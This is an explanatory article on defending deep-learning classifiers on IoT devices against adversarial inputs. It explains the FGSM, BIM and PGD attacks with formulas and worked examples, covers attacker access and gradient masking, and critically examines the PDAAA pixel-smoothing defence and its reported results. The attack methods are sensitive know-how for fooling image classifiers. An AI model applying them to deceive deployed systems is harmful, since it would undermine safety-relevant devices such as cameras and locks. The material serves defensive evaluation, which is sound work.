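# Defending deep learning on Internet of Things devices against adversarial inputs: filtering, training and detection under resource limits

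## Adversarial inputs, small devices and the places a defence can run

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of everyday and industrial objects, such as cameras, meters, wearables and machine sensors, that gather data and exchange it over a network. Many of them now run neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from examples. A doorbell camera may use one to detect people, and a farm sensor may use one to recognise diseased leaves. These small networks, like much larger ones, can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly in a direction calculated to make the network give a wrong answer. A person looking at such a picture would not notice the change.

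Researchers have studied defences against adversarial examples for more than a decade, but most of this work assumes a workstation or a data centre. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025 on the security of models that run on the device itself. About a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers addressed them. The selection was probably narrow, since such defences do exist.

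### Measuring a small change

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel in colour. Here $x$ is the original list and $x'$ is the altered one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual definition, in which $x'$ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and its distance from $x$ is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget.

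Papers measure the distance between an original image and its altered version with one of three norms. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of the changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives an L0 of 1 and an L∞ of 255 on the usual 0–255 scale. Brightening every pixel by one level gives an L∞ of 1 and the largest possible L0. A defence that looks for a few odd pixels is much better suited to the single-pixel change than to the uniform brightening.

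Some papers measure pixels from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 in one paper equals a budget of about 0.031 in another. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norms used to set these budgets match real threats poorly. They argue for using them anyway because a model that fails against bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too.

### How FGSM, BIM and PGD work

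During training, a loss function $J$ measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise it. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full budget:

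$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

where $y$ is the true class. Here is one such step on three invented pixel values with $\epsilon = 8$, followed by clipping to the valid range:

| Original value | Gradient | Sign | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.020 | +1 | 128 | 128 |
| 64 | −0.001 | −1 | 56 | 56 |
| 253 | +0.005 | +1 | 261 | 255 |

The final changes are +8, −8 and +2, which gives an L0 of 3, an L∞ of 8 and an L2 of about 11.5. Multiplying each change by its pixel's gradient and adding the products gives a predicted rise in the loss of 0.178. The middle pixel moved as far as the first, although it affects the loss a twentieth as much, because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient.

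Small changes to three pixels achieve little, but the effects of small changes to many pixels add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed with a linear model. If the model's $n$ weights have average magnitude $m$, the worst change within an L∞ budget of $\epsilon$ shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. The shift therefore grows with the size of the image even though the budget stays fixed. With $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.031$, the output shifts by about 0.95 for a colour image of 32×32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, and by nine times as much for one of 96×96 pixels, which has nine times as many values. Neural networks are not linear, but they behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a 0–1 scale, FGSM made one type of neural network misread 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set.

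The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps instead of one big one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, defined it as

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the clipping pulls every pixel back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. They used steps of one grey level, and their rule for the number of steps gives ten for a budget of 8. Because the attack recomputes the gradient at each step, it can follow a curve that FGSM overshoots. On 50,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection, FGSM halved the accuracy of a large classifier even at the smallest budgets, and BIM did more damage than FGSM at every budget below 48.

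Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but begins from a random point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\right)$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ projects back into it. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. A defence paper that reports both BIM and PGD has therefore not tested two very different things: Carlini and colleagues call them nearly identical, and warn against relying on FGSM alone, since some defences stop it almost perfectly and stop little else.

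### What the attacker knows

All three attacks need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires access to the model. In *David and Goliath*, a study of networks on microcontrollers, Costa and Pinto (2024) sort attackers by that access. White-box attackers have the architecture and all the weights. Grey-box attackers see only the probability that the model gives to each class, and black-box attackers see only the final label. Carlini and colleagues instead count seeing the probabilities as a form of black-box access.

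Keeping the model secret gives limited protection, because adversarial examples often fool models other than the one they were made on. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the example on a substitute model and uses it against the target. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a second network to resist FGSM, but it still misclassified 19.6% of the adversarial examples made on the original network. The original misclassified 40.9% of those made on the new one. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than direct ones. The hardened network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 64% accuracy under transfer and other black-box attacks and 46% under their strongest white-box attack. If the device is mass-produced, though, the attacker may not need a separate substitute, because a buyer can open one unit and try to extract the model that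 thousands of others run.

An attacker may know every weight of a classifier without knowing that a filter runs in front of it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, for instance by computing the gradient through the filter and classifier together. Carlini and colleagues regard adaptive attacks as the test that matters, and call evaluation against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". They follow an old principle of cryptography that a defender should assume the method is public and keep secret only something easy to replace, such as a key.

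The most common reason a weak defence looks strong is gradient masking, in which the defence hides useful gradients while the model stays vulnerable. Suppose a filter rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient through the filter is zero almost everywhere, and FGSM has no sign to follow. The harmful inputs still exist, and an attacker can find them by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient, or by transfer from an unfiltered model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "shattered" for gradients destroyed in this way. It also describes defences that randomise the gradient, and defences that chain so many network evaluations that the gradient explodes or vanishes. A practical sign of masking is that an attack that uses no gradients does better than a white-box attack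 that has them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference of that year and found that seven relied on effects of this kind. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a later study in which adaptive attacks broke all thirteen of the defences tested, which dated from 2018 to 2020. It names two approaches that hold up, adversarial training and certified methods. Adversarial training puts adversarial examples into the training data, but it scales poorly and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Certified methods prove that no adversarial example exists within some distance of an input, but that distance is usually tiny and the computation is heavy. Neither approach seems well suited to a battery-powered sensor.

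### How an attack reaches a device

An attacker can alter the scene in front of the camera. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed them with a handheld phone, without carefully controlling the light or angle. A large fraction still fooled the classifier. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) presented images and solid objects that stay adversarial as the viewpoint changes. Related work has used patterned spectacle frames against face recognition, and a printed patch that causes an error of the attacker's choice in any scene that contains it.

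An attacker can also interfere with the sensor, for example by shining light into a lens, so that it records an unchanged scene incorrectly. Costa and Pinto mention sensor tampering but leave it out of their experiments, as do most researchers in this area.

The remaining route is the link, because a camera that sends its pictures elsewhere for classification exposes them on the way. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in 6G Network-Assisted IoT Systems* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) treats the transmission phase as a target in its own right. Someone who controls the link can set each pixel to an exact value. The obvious defence is to encrypt and authenticate the traffic, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a 2024 survey that describes TLS, the standard protocol for secure connections, as too heavy for microcontrollers. This is probably truer of the smallest chips than of larger ones. Running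 the model on the device prevents this attack because the pictures never leave it.

In their plain form, FGSM, BIM and PGD assume that the attacker can set exact pixel values. This suits an attacker who alters images on the network link, but it poorly describes one who puts a sticker on a road sign. Papers on IoT defences often use the sticker as their opening example and then test against these three attacks.

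### The hardware

A microcontroller is a complete computer on one chip, built to be cheap and to run for months on a small battery. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one as having about 128 KB of working memory and 1 MB of flash storage, and puts clock speeds for this class between 20 and 200 MHz. Two popular models have more memory and slightly faster clocks: the STM32F7 has about 320 KB and runs at 216 MHz, and the ESP32 has 520 KB and two cores that run at up to 240 MHz. Costa and Pinto add that these chips lack the memory-management unit that a Unix-like operating system needs, so a defence written as a Python library has to be rewritten before it can run on them.

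A 96×96-pixel colour image takes 27,648 bytes at one byte per value, about a fifth of a 128 KB memory. A filter that needs a second copy of the image takes another fifth, and the network still needs room for its intermediate results.

The clearest measurement of time and energy is for a specialised chip, Syntiant's NDP120, which is built for always-on listening and recognises a spoken keyword in about 4.3 milliseconds using 35 microjoules. Somvanshi and colleagues give only loose estimates of the advantage of such chips over an ordinary microcontroller, ten times in one place and orders of magnitude in another. This implies that an ordinary microcontroller would use at least several hundred microjoules for the same task. Even on the NDP120, a defence that runs the network ten extra times per input would raise the total to about 47 milliseconds and 385 microjoules.

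Gateways, the local computers between the devices and the internet, have far more resources than microcontrollers. A Jetson board, Nvidia's small computer with a graphics processor, runs Linux, has gigabytes of memory and draws watts of power, while a microcontroller draws milliwatts. Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator that plugs into such a host, draws about 2 watts and classifies nearly 400 images a second with MobileNet V2, a compact vision network, or about 2.5 milliseconds and 5 millijoules per image.

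A server has more memory and computing power than a small device. Even a modest desktop computer with 8 GB of memory has about 26,000 times as much as the STM32F7. But running the defence on a server adds a round-trip delay, uses bandwidth, and requires the device to send away data that may be private.

Quantisation makes neural networks small enough to fit on a microcontroller. Training normally produces weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantisation to 8 bits replaces each weight with a whole number from −128 to 127, and a shared scale and zero point are used to convert back. With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 0, a weight of 0.437 becomes 22, which stands for 0.44. The model shrinks to about a quarter of its size, usually with little loss of accuracy. The chip can also compute in integers, which many microcontrollers need because they have no floating-point hardware. The rounding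 also affects attacks, as a later section explains.

### Two kinds of service, and where a defence can run

"Service" has two meanings in this field. In deep learning as a service, a provider such as IBM rents out a platform on which customers build, train and run networks without managing the machines. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use this meaning in *Progressive Defense Against Adversarial Attacks for Deep Learning as a Service*. Their method, PDAAA, protects such a service by searching each image for a few influential pixels and smoothing only those. A defence can also be a service itself, hosted on one machine and used by many devices. *FDA3* (2020), a federated defence for cloud-based industrial IoT applications, is closer to this second meaning. In federated learning, devices train locally and a server merges their updates. PDAAA is designed to protect a service, but a method of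 its kind could also be hosted as one.

A defence can run on the device, on a gateway or on a server. The choice depends on computing power and on where the attacker alters the data, since a defence helps only if it acts after the alteration. A filter on a gateway cleans a picture that someone altered between the camera and the gateway, but it can't protect a model inside the camera, which produces its output before the picture reaches the gateway.

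A defence can add computation during training or during inference, when the finished model handles an input. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, but a server does it before the product ships, and the device then runs a network of the same size as before. A filter needs no retraining, but the device has to run it on every image, attacked or not. PDAAA belongs with the filters because it leaves the trained model unchanged and runs a new search for each image.

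### Counting successes

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the system classifies correctly with the defence switched on. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. This figure is an upper bound, because a better attack might lower it. The defence success rate, which Wang and colleagues report, is the share of successful adversarial examples that the defence returns to the right class.

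Suppose an undefended model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 800 of those. If a filter restores the correct label for 600 of the 800, its defence success rate is 75%. Robust accuracy with the filter on is between 60% and 70%, depending on how many of the 100 images that resisted the attack are still classified correctly. This range ignores any of the 100 images misclassified before the attack that the filter happens to correct. With the filter on, accuracy on clean images could be almost anything, because the defence success rate doesn't measure it.

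The formula makes the gap plain. Kurakin and colleagues defined the same quantity under the name "destruction rate", for any transformation $T$ of an image. Let $C$ be 1 when the model is right about an image and 0 when it is wrong:

$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(x_k)\,\bigl(1 - C(x'_k)\bigr)\,C(T(x'_k))}{\sum_k C(x_k)\,\bigl(1 - C(x'_k)\bigr)}$$

The defence success rate applies the transformation only to the altered image, $x'_k$, so it doesn't measure the effect on clean images. For example, a "defence" for a detector with two answers, person and no person, could simply reverse whatever the model answers. Every successful adversarial example has produced the wrong answer, so reversing it gives the right one, and the defence success rate is 100%. But if the model was right on 90% of clean images, its clean accuracy falls to 10%.

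Filters blur inputs and discard detail, and most of the inputs a device receives are clean. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, a filter that lowers accuracy on clean inputs by two percentage points adds about twenty errors for each attack it could stop. That may be acceptable for a door lock, but it almost certainly is not for a people counter.

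## Progressive filtering: finding and smoothing the pixels that matter

Wang and colleagues wanted to alter fewer pixels mainly to save computation, though doing so also preserves more detail. They object that earlier filters, such as a second network trained to clean up images, process every pixel. Most of that work is unnecessary if only a few pixels determine whether the model goes wrong. PDAAA therefore alters only the most influential pixels, replacing each with the average of its neighbours.

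The idea that a few pixels can decide the outcome comes from the one-pixel attack. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) recoloured a single pixel in each CIFAR-10 picture and changed the answers of three networks on 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of the pictures. PDAAA reuses most of this attack's search procedure for defence. Oddly, Wang and colleagues test PDAAA against FGSM, BIM and PGD, but not against the one-pixel attack. They class the three methods they test as "global" attacks because these disturb the whole image.

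The paper never defines "progressive". The word most likely refers to the search, which improves its candidates generation by generation, because the user fixes the number of pixels before the search starts and the smoothing happens only once.

*PDAAA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is a peer-reviewed version of their 2020 work, published at TrustCom, a conference on trust and security in computing. The abstract describes the method in the same words, but it claims only a "dramatically reduced computation cost", whereas in 2020 they claimed to cut the resources needed for model training by 50%. They also corrected the name of one rival method, which they had called PixelDefend in 2020 while citing a paper on something else.

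### Sensitive points

Wang and colleagues define a sensitive point as a pixel that, when changed slightly, makes the network predict wrongly. In their example, changing one pixel in a 32×32 picture of a dog makes the network label it "kitten". They then extend the term to a set of pixels that together change the prediction.

To turn this into a search problem, let $X$ be the image, $s$ a list of changes to its pixels, and $f$ the network's confidence in its present answer. The search looks for

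$$\min_{s} \; f(X + s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|s\|_0 \le d$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels the search may change. The confidence has to be that of the class the network currently predicts, because the defender doesn't know the true class. An attacker does know it, and Su and colleagues could minimise the true class's probability directly.

The formula doesn't quite match the definition because it limits how many pixels change but not by how much, as Su and colleagues say of their own attack. A pixel therefore counts as sensitive if turning it from dark grey to bright yellow changes the answer, even if a slight change wouldn't. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes an attack that also limits the size of the changes, by including the distortion in the score that the search optimises. It fooled three networks by changing five pixels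 by an average of 19.39 levels per colour channel. A similar term would bring PDAAA's search into line with its definition, but Wang and colleagues don't include one.

### Searching with differential evolution

The search method is differential evolution, which Storn and Price designed for functions with many local minima or no usable gradient (*Differential Evolution*, 1997). It keeps a population of candidate solutions and combines them to make new ones. A new candidate replaces an existing one only if it scores at least as well.

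Each candidate needs one run of the network, and the method uses only the output probabilities. Wang and colleagues say they chose it because it gets stuck in local minima less often than gradient descent and works when gradients are unavailable. The second reason is stronger for an attacker than for a defender, who usually owns the model. With gradients, a single backward pass would estimate the influence of every pixel, but the estimate would hold only for small changes. Software built to run a trained network on a small device also may not compute gradients.

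A candidate describes each pixel it changes with five numbers, $(x, y, r, g, b)$, for its position and new colour, so changing 10 pixels takes 50 numbers and changing 100 takes 500. The search starts from 400 random candidates. Wang and colleagues don't say how to draw them, but a programmer could follow Su and colleagues, who drew positions uniformly across the image and colours from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.

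In each generation, every candidate $x_i$ faces one challenger. Mutation builds the challenger's raw material from three other candidates picked at random:

$$v_i = x_{r_1} + \alpha\,(x_{r_2} - x_{r_3})$$

Here is the calculation for one pixel, with invented values and the published scale factor $\alpha = 0.5$:

| | x | y | r | g | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_{r_1}$ | 10 | 12 | 200 | 40 | 60 |
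| $x_{r_2}$ | 20 | 8 | 90 | 100 | 30 |
| $x_{r_3}$ | 14 | 16 | 50 | 140 | 10 |
| Half the difference | 3 | −4 | 20 | −20 | 10 |
| Mutant $v_i$ | 13 | 8 | 220 | 20 | 70 |

The search makes large jumps at first because the candidates lie far apart. The jumps shrink automatically as better candidates replace worse ones and the population draws together. If a number leaves its valid range, PDAAA replaces it with a random valid one. A program also has to round the coordinates to whole pixels, though the paper doesn't mention this.

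Crossover mixes the mutant with the existing candidate, one number at a time:

$$u_{j,i} = \begin{cases} v_{j,i} & \text{if } \mathrm{rnd}(0,1) \le CR \ \text{ or } \ j = j_{rnd} \\ x_{j,i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $CR = 0.8$, each number comes from the mutant about four times in five, and the randomly chosen index $j_{rnd}$ guarantees that at least one does. (Wang and colleagues print 1 and 0 in place of $v_{j,i}$ and $x_{j,i}$ in their equation, but their program listing is correct.) If the existing candidate is (5, 25, 30, 180, 90) and the random draws keep only its second number, the challenger is (13, 25, 220, 20, 70). Its position, (13, 25), matches neither parent's, because crossover treats the two coordinates as unrelated numbers. Roughly a third of the pixels in a challenger get a mixed position like this.

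Selection then compares the two:

$$x_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } f(u_i) \le f(x_i) \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the network's confidence in "cat" is 0.90 with the old candidate's change and 0.84 with the challenger's, the challenger replaces the old candidate. Here $f(u_i)$ is the confidence after applying the candidate to the image. It makes more sense to read "applying" as replacing the pixel's colour than as adding to it. Wang and colleagues write it as an addition, but the colours run from 0 to 255, so adding them could only brighten a pixel.

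The search stops and returns the first candidate that changes the predicted label. If none does, it stops after 100 generations, having run the network about 40,000 times. The listing doesn't specify what to return in that case. A programmer could leave the image unfiltered or smooth the best candidate's pixels anyway. Leaving it unfiltered would avoid smoothing clean images that the model classifies confidently, but would also let through any attack whose label the search fails to change.

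Most of the settings come from the one-pixel attack:

| Setting | Wang and colleagues | Su and colleagues | Advice of Storn and Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 400 | 400 | 5 to 10 times the number of variables |
| Scale factor | 0.5 | 0.5 | Start with 0.5 |
| Crossover probability | 0.8 | No crossover | 0.1, or 0.9 to 1.0 for speed |
| Maximum generations | 100 | 100 | None |
| Pixels changed | 10 in the listing; 1, 10, 50 and 100 in tests | 1, 3 and 5 | Not applicable |

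A population of 400 is within the advised range for ten pixels, which is 250 to 500. For 100 pixels the advised range is 2,500 to 5,000, and Wang and colleagues don't mention raising the population. The advice is only a rule of thumb. Storn and Price themselves solved test problems of 100 variables with populations of 20 or 25, though this took between 32,000 and 74,000 evaluations. PDAAA would have about 40,000 evaluations for 500 variables. However, it only needs a solution that changes the label, not the best one, and that gets easier as the number of pixels grows.

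For a single pixel, by contrast, the search is larger than necessary. The same 40,000 runs would be enough to try 39 colours at each of the 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 picture, without any evolution.

### Smoothing the pixels

The smoothing step uses only the positions the search returns and discards the colours. Each sensitive pixel takes the mean value of the pixels that touch it:

$$\bar{P}(x,y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{(a,b)\in N(x,y)} P(a,b)$$

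Here $N(x,y)$ is the 3×3 block around the sensitive pixel, without the pixel itself. The divisor $m$ is the number of neighbours within the image, which is eight for an interior pixel, five along an edge and three in a corner. For a colour image, the program does this calculation separately for red, green and blue.

If a pixel has the value 250 and its eight neighbours are 100, 102, 98, 101, 99, 103, 97 and 100, smoothing replaces it with their average, 100. This would almost perfectly remove a single bright dot that an attacker had added to a grey wall, but it would also remove a real bright dot, such as a distant lamp.

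The published listing does not produce this result because it writes the mean to the wrong pixel. Wang and colleagues use the variables $x$ and $y$ to step through the neighbours, then write the mean to position $(x, y)$. By then the variables hold the position of the last neighbour, below and to the right, so the program would overwrite that neighbour and leave the sensitive pixel unchanged. On the last row or column, it would try to write outside the image. Writing to the sensitive pixel's own stored coordinates fixes this. The mistake is probably in the printed listing rather than in the code they ran, since their equation is correct. They also define $x$ as the vertical coordinate but check it against the image's width, which is harmless for the square images they tested but wrong for the non-square images most cameras produce.

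The filter also needs a rule for sensitive pixels that touch each other. If 100 sensitive pixels were scattered at random over a CIFAR-10 picture, more than half would touch at least one other. If one of the eight neighbours above were also an altered pixel, at 250 instead of 100, the mean would be 118.75. The listing changes the image as it goes, so the second pixel's mean would include the first one's new value, and the result would depend on the order in which the pixels were processed. Writing to a copy would fix the order problem, but both means would still include an altered value. Leaving sensitive pixels out of the average would prevent this, but it wouldn't work for a pixel whose neighbours are all sensitive.

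### Whether these are the attacker's pixels

PDAAA's search is itself an attack, because it looks for pixels that would push the model away from its current answer. That answer is wrong on an altered image but usually right on a clean one, where the search looks for pixels that would make the model wrong. The method does not distinguish between the two cases. The defence also assumes that the pixels that can change a wrong answer are the ones that caused it.

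This is plausible for a one-pixel attack. The altered pixel alone causes the wrong answer, so restoring its colour must bring back the right one, and a search over single pixels has a fair chance of finding it. But other pixels could also change the answer, because sensitive pixels are common in unattacked pictures. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, ran the attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and succeeded on 33% of them with ResNet, a deep network, and on 59% with the much smaller LeNet. Wang and colleagues tested PDAAA on networks of both families. If a third or more of ordinary pictures contain a pixel that can change the answer, finding one is poor evidence of an attack.

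Vargas and Su then took each successful change and applied the same colour change somewhere else in the picture:

| Where the change went | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| One random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| One of the eight neighbouring pixels | 33.1% | 31.3% |

The low rates for random pixels support Wang and colleagues, because they show that position matters a great deal. But Vargas and Su conclude from the rates for neighbouring pixels that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the patches of the image that feed a given part of the network, rather than in individual pixels. This probably helps the search, since a candidate close to a good position often scores well and can lead others there. But the search may also stop one pixel away from the one the attacker altered. In the grey-wall example, PDAAA would then raise a harmless pixel from about 100 to 118.75 and leave the bright dot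 in place.

The assumption is much harder to defend for FGSM, BIM and PGD, which can change every pixel. Wang and colleagues attribute their weak results with a single pixel to the search rarely finding the "actual sensitive points" of the adversarial example, but it isn't clear which points those would be when an attack has altered all 1,024 pixels. Smoothing 100 of them leaves 924 as the attacker made them. In the linear model from the previous section, where the effects of many small changes add up, smoothing a tenth of the pixels removes about a tenth of the effect, unless those pixels contribute far more than the rest.

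Averaging also does not reliably remove the change from the pixels it treats. Suppose a flat grey patch has the value 100 and FGSM moves each pixel up or down by 8. If four of a pixel's neighbours went up and four went down, their mean is 100 and the smoothing works. If all eight went up, their mean is 108 and the smoothed pixel is still off by 8. Wang and colleagues justify the averaging by claiming that sensitive pixels differ most from their surroundings because they have the most influence on the output, but a pixel can strongly influence the output and still have the same colour as its neighbours.

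A better argument for the method is that a small correction may be enough. If an attack has pushed an image only just across the boundary between two classes, undoing a tenth of the push could bring it back. Wang and colleagues set BIM to stop once the model gave a wrong answer, which should leave many images close to the boundary. By this argument, PDAAA should do well against BIM, but it did far better against FGSM, as the next section shows.

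An attacker can also push further. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes another defence that attacks its own inputs but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the result. It counts the steps needed to change the model's answer and rejects the input if there are too many. It does this because an attack had broken an earlier defence that only checked whether random noise changed the answer, and counting steps would have stopped that attack. An input whose answer is hard to change can therefore be a sign of an attack. In PDAAA, the search would simply fail on such an image.

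The simplest way to test the assumption would be to smooth the same number of randomly chosen pixels and compare the results, but Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. The comparison matters most at 100 pixels, because each starting candidate then recolours about a tenth of the image at random. If that alone changes the label, the search ends almost at once and returns positions that are close to random. Any benefit would then come from smoothing a tenth of the image, which requires no search.

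## What progressive filtering gains and what it costs

Wang and colleagues tested PDAAA on a Windows desktop with 8 GB of memory and a GTX 1050 Ti, an inexpensive graphics card. They ran nothing on an IoT device. They trained three image classifiers, LeNet, AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet, on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. For each network and data set, they made 10,000 adversarial examples with each of FGSM, BIM and PGD, filtered them, and counted how many the network then classified correctly. Because the search is random, they repeated each test three times and averaged the results.

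All the examples came from images that the network had classified correctly, and any image on which an attack failed was replaced with another. The results are therefore defence success rates.

Most of the examples were also made from the networks' training images. For CIFAR-10, 8,333 of every 10,000 came from the training set and 1,667 from the test set. Networks usually classify their training images better than new ones, so an altered training image is probably easier to restore to the right class. A success rate of 84% could, for instance, consist of 90% on training images and 54% on test images. Wang and colleagues don't report the two groups separately, although a deployed camera captures only new images.

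### Success rates

These are the results for ResNet on CIFAR-10:

| Pixels smoothed | Share of the image | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.43% | 0.26% | 0.23% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 52.23% | 2.18% | 1.69% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 70.11% | 17.18% | 14.45% |
| 100 | 9.8% | 84.26% | 32.25% | 21.33% |

The BIM and PGD columns are roughly as expected, since these attacks can alter all 1,024 pixels and even the largest setting smooths fewer than a tenth of them. The FGSM column is much harder to explain, because FGSM also alters nearly every pixel, yet smoothing only ten pixels rescued more than half of the images.

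Wang and colleagues suggest that smoothing more pixels would improve the result against PGD. Going from 50 pixels to 100 added about 0.14 percentage points per pixel, less than half the rate between 10 and 50. Even if the rate stopped falling, PDAAA would need to smooth about 530 pixels, or half the image, rather than only a few, to match the 80.92% they quote for the best rival method.

The other networks gave similar results. This table shows the success rates with 100 pixels smoothed, next to each network's accuracy on unaltered images without the filter:

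| Data set | Network | Accuracy without filter | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 91.15% | 84.26% | 32.25% | 21.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 78.46% | 83.57% | 36.68% | 21.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 72.69% | 85.13% | 38.97% | 23.16% |
| MNIST | ResNet | 97.25% | 80.06% | 36.25% | 31.27% |
| MNIST | AlexNet | 90.32% | 87.27% | 39.74% | 34.10% |
| MNIST | LeNet | 97.92% | 86.18% | 40.61% | 38.91% |

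The method seems to work about equally well on all three networks, as Wang and colleagues claim. Their claim that it works better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 is true of every pairing here except ResNet under FGSM. Part of the advantage may come from image size, since 100 pixels make up 12.8% of an MNIST image.

The BIM result can also be used to roughly estimate robust accuracy, which is easier to compare with other defences. ResNet classified 91.15% of clean images correctly, and BIM fooled it on 93.15% of the images it attacked. If the filter corrects 32.25% of those, the network is right on about 27% of all images. The images that resisted BIM add at most 6 points, depending on how many of them the filter makes the network misclassify. Robust accuracy is therefore between 27% and 34%, compared with about 6% without the filter.

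That is a real improvement, but adversarial training does better. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under an attack designed against that network, whereas the BIM attack here did not account for the filter.

### An FGSM budget of 0.55

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between the attacks to the size of the changes. They argue that BIM and PGD alter an image less than FGSM does, which makes the pixels that matter harder to find in the search. They gave FGSM a perturbation budget of 0.55 and BIM a budget of 0.03. For PGD they started at 0.03 and worked downwards, but did not report the final value.

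They chose the FGSM budget by trial. A budget of 0.01 fooled the model on 1.30% of the validation images, 0.55 on 82.79% and 0.85 on 99.21%. They rejected the larger values because people could no longer recognise the images, and settled on 0.55 as a compromise.

They don't state the scale of their pixel values. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.55 is 140 grey levels out of 255, and FGSM would turn a flat mid-grey picture into a pattern of pure black and white dots. Any budget of at least 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier could then tell the pictures apart, whatever filter ran in front of it. A high success rate for the defence within such a budget would only show that FGSM is far from the strongest attack.

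Some researchers scale pixels from −1 to 1 instead, which would make 0.55 equal to 70 grey levels. A scale of 0 to 255 is very unlikely, because the change would be about half a grey level, far too small to fool a network on 83% of images. Depending on which plausible scale applies, the budget is roughly 9 or 18 times the 8 grey levels that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10.

The BIM budget may also be misleading. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (Wang and Yu, 2019; a different Wang) attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 levels. FGSM cut its accuracy from 91.59% to 57.31%, and PGD cut it to 1.32%, so PGD fooled the network on fewer than three times as many images as FGSM did. In the PDAAA experiments, with a nominal budget of 0.01, BIM fooled ResNet on 76.52% of images and FGSM on 1.30%, a ratio of almost 60.

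One possible explanation is that Wang and colleagues used $\epsilon$ for the size of each BIM step rather than for the whole budget. They write that BIM adds only a little disturbance at each step, and that this is why FGSM needs a larger $\epsilon$. They also found that BIM gained nothing after about ten steps, so on this reading the total change could reach 0.30.

This might also explain why BIM was hard to defend against even though it stopped as soon as the model misclassified the image. A single step of 0.03 is about as large as the total change allowed in most CIFAR-10 tests, so the step that crosses the boundary between two classes could move the image well past it.

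None of this explains why smoothing ten pixels undid so many FGSM attacks. An oversized FGSM step may push images into regions where almost any further change alters the network's prediction. If so, smoothing ten random pixels should work nearly as well, but Wang and colleagues did not make that comparison. There does not seem to be an independent replication that would settle this.

### The comparison with other defences

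The claim that PDAAA outperforms the state of the art rests on one comparison, for ResNet on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PDAAA, 100 pixels | 84.26% | 21.23% |
| Adversarial-Dual-Network | 82.71% | 80.92% |
| Adversarial-Network | 77.23% | 75.04% |
| Adversarial-PGD | 57.73% | 55.72% |

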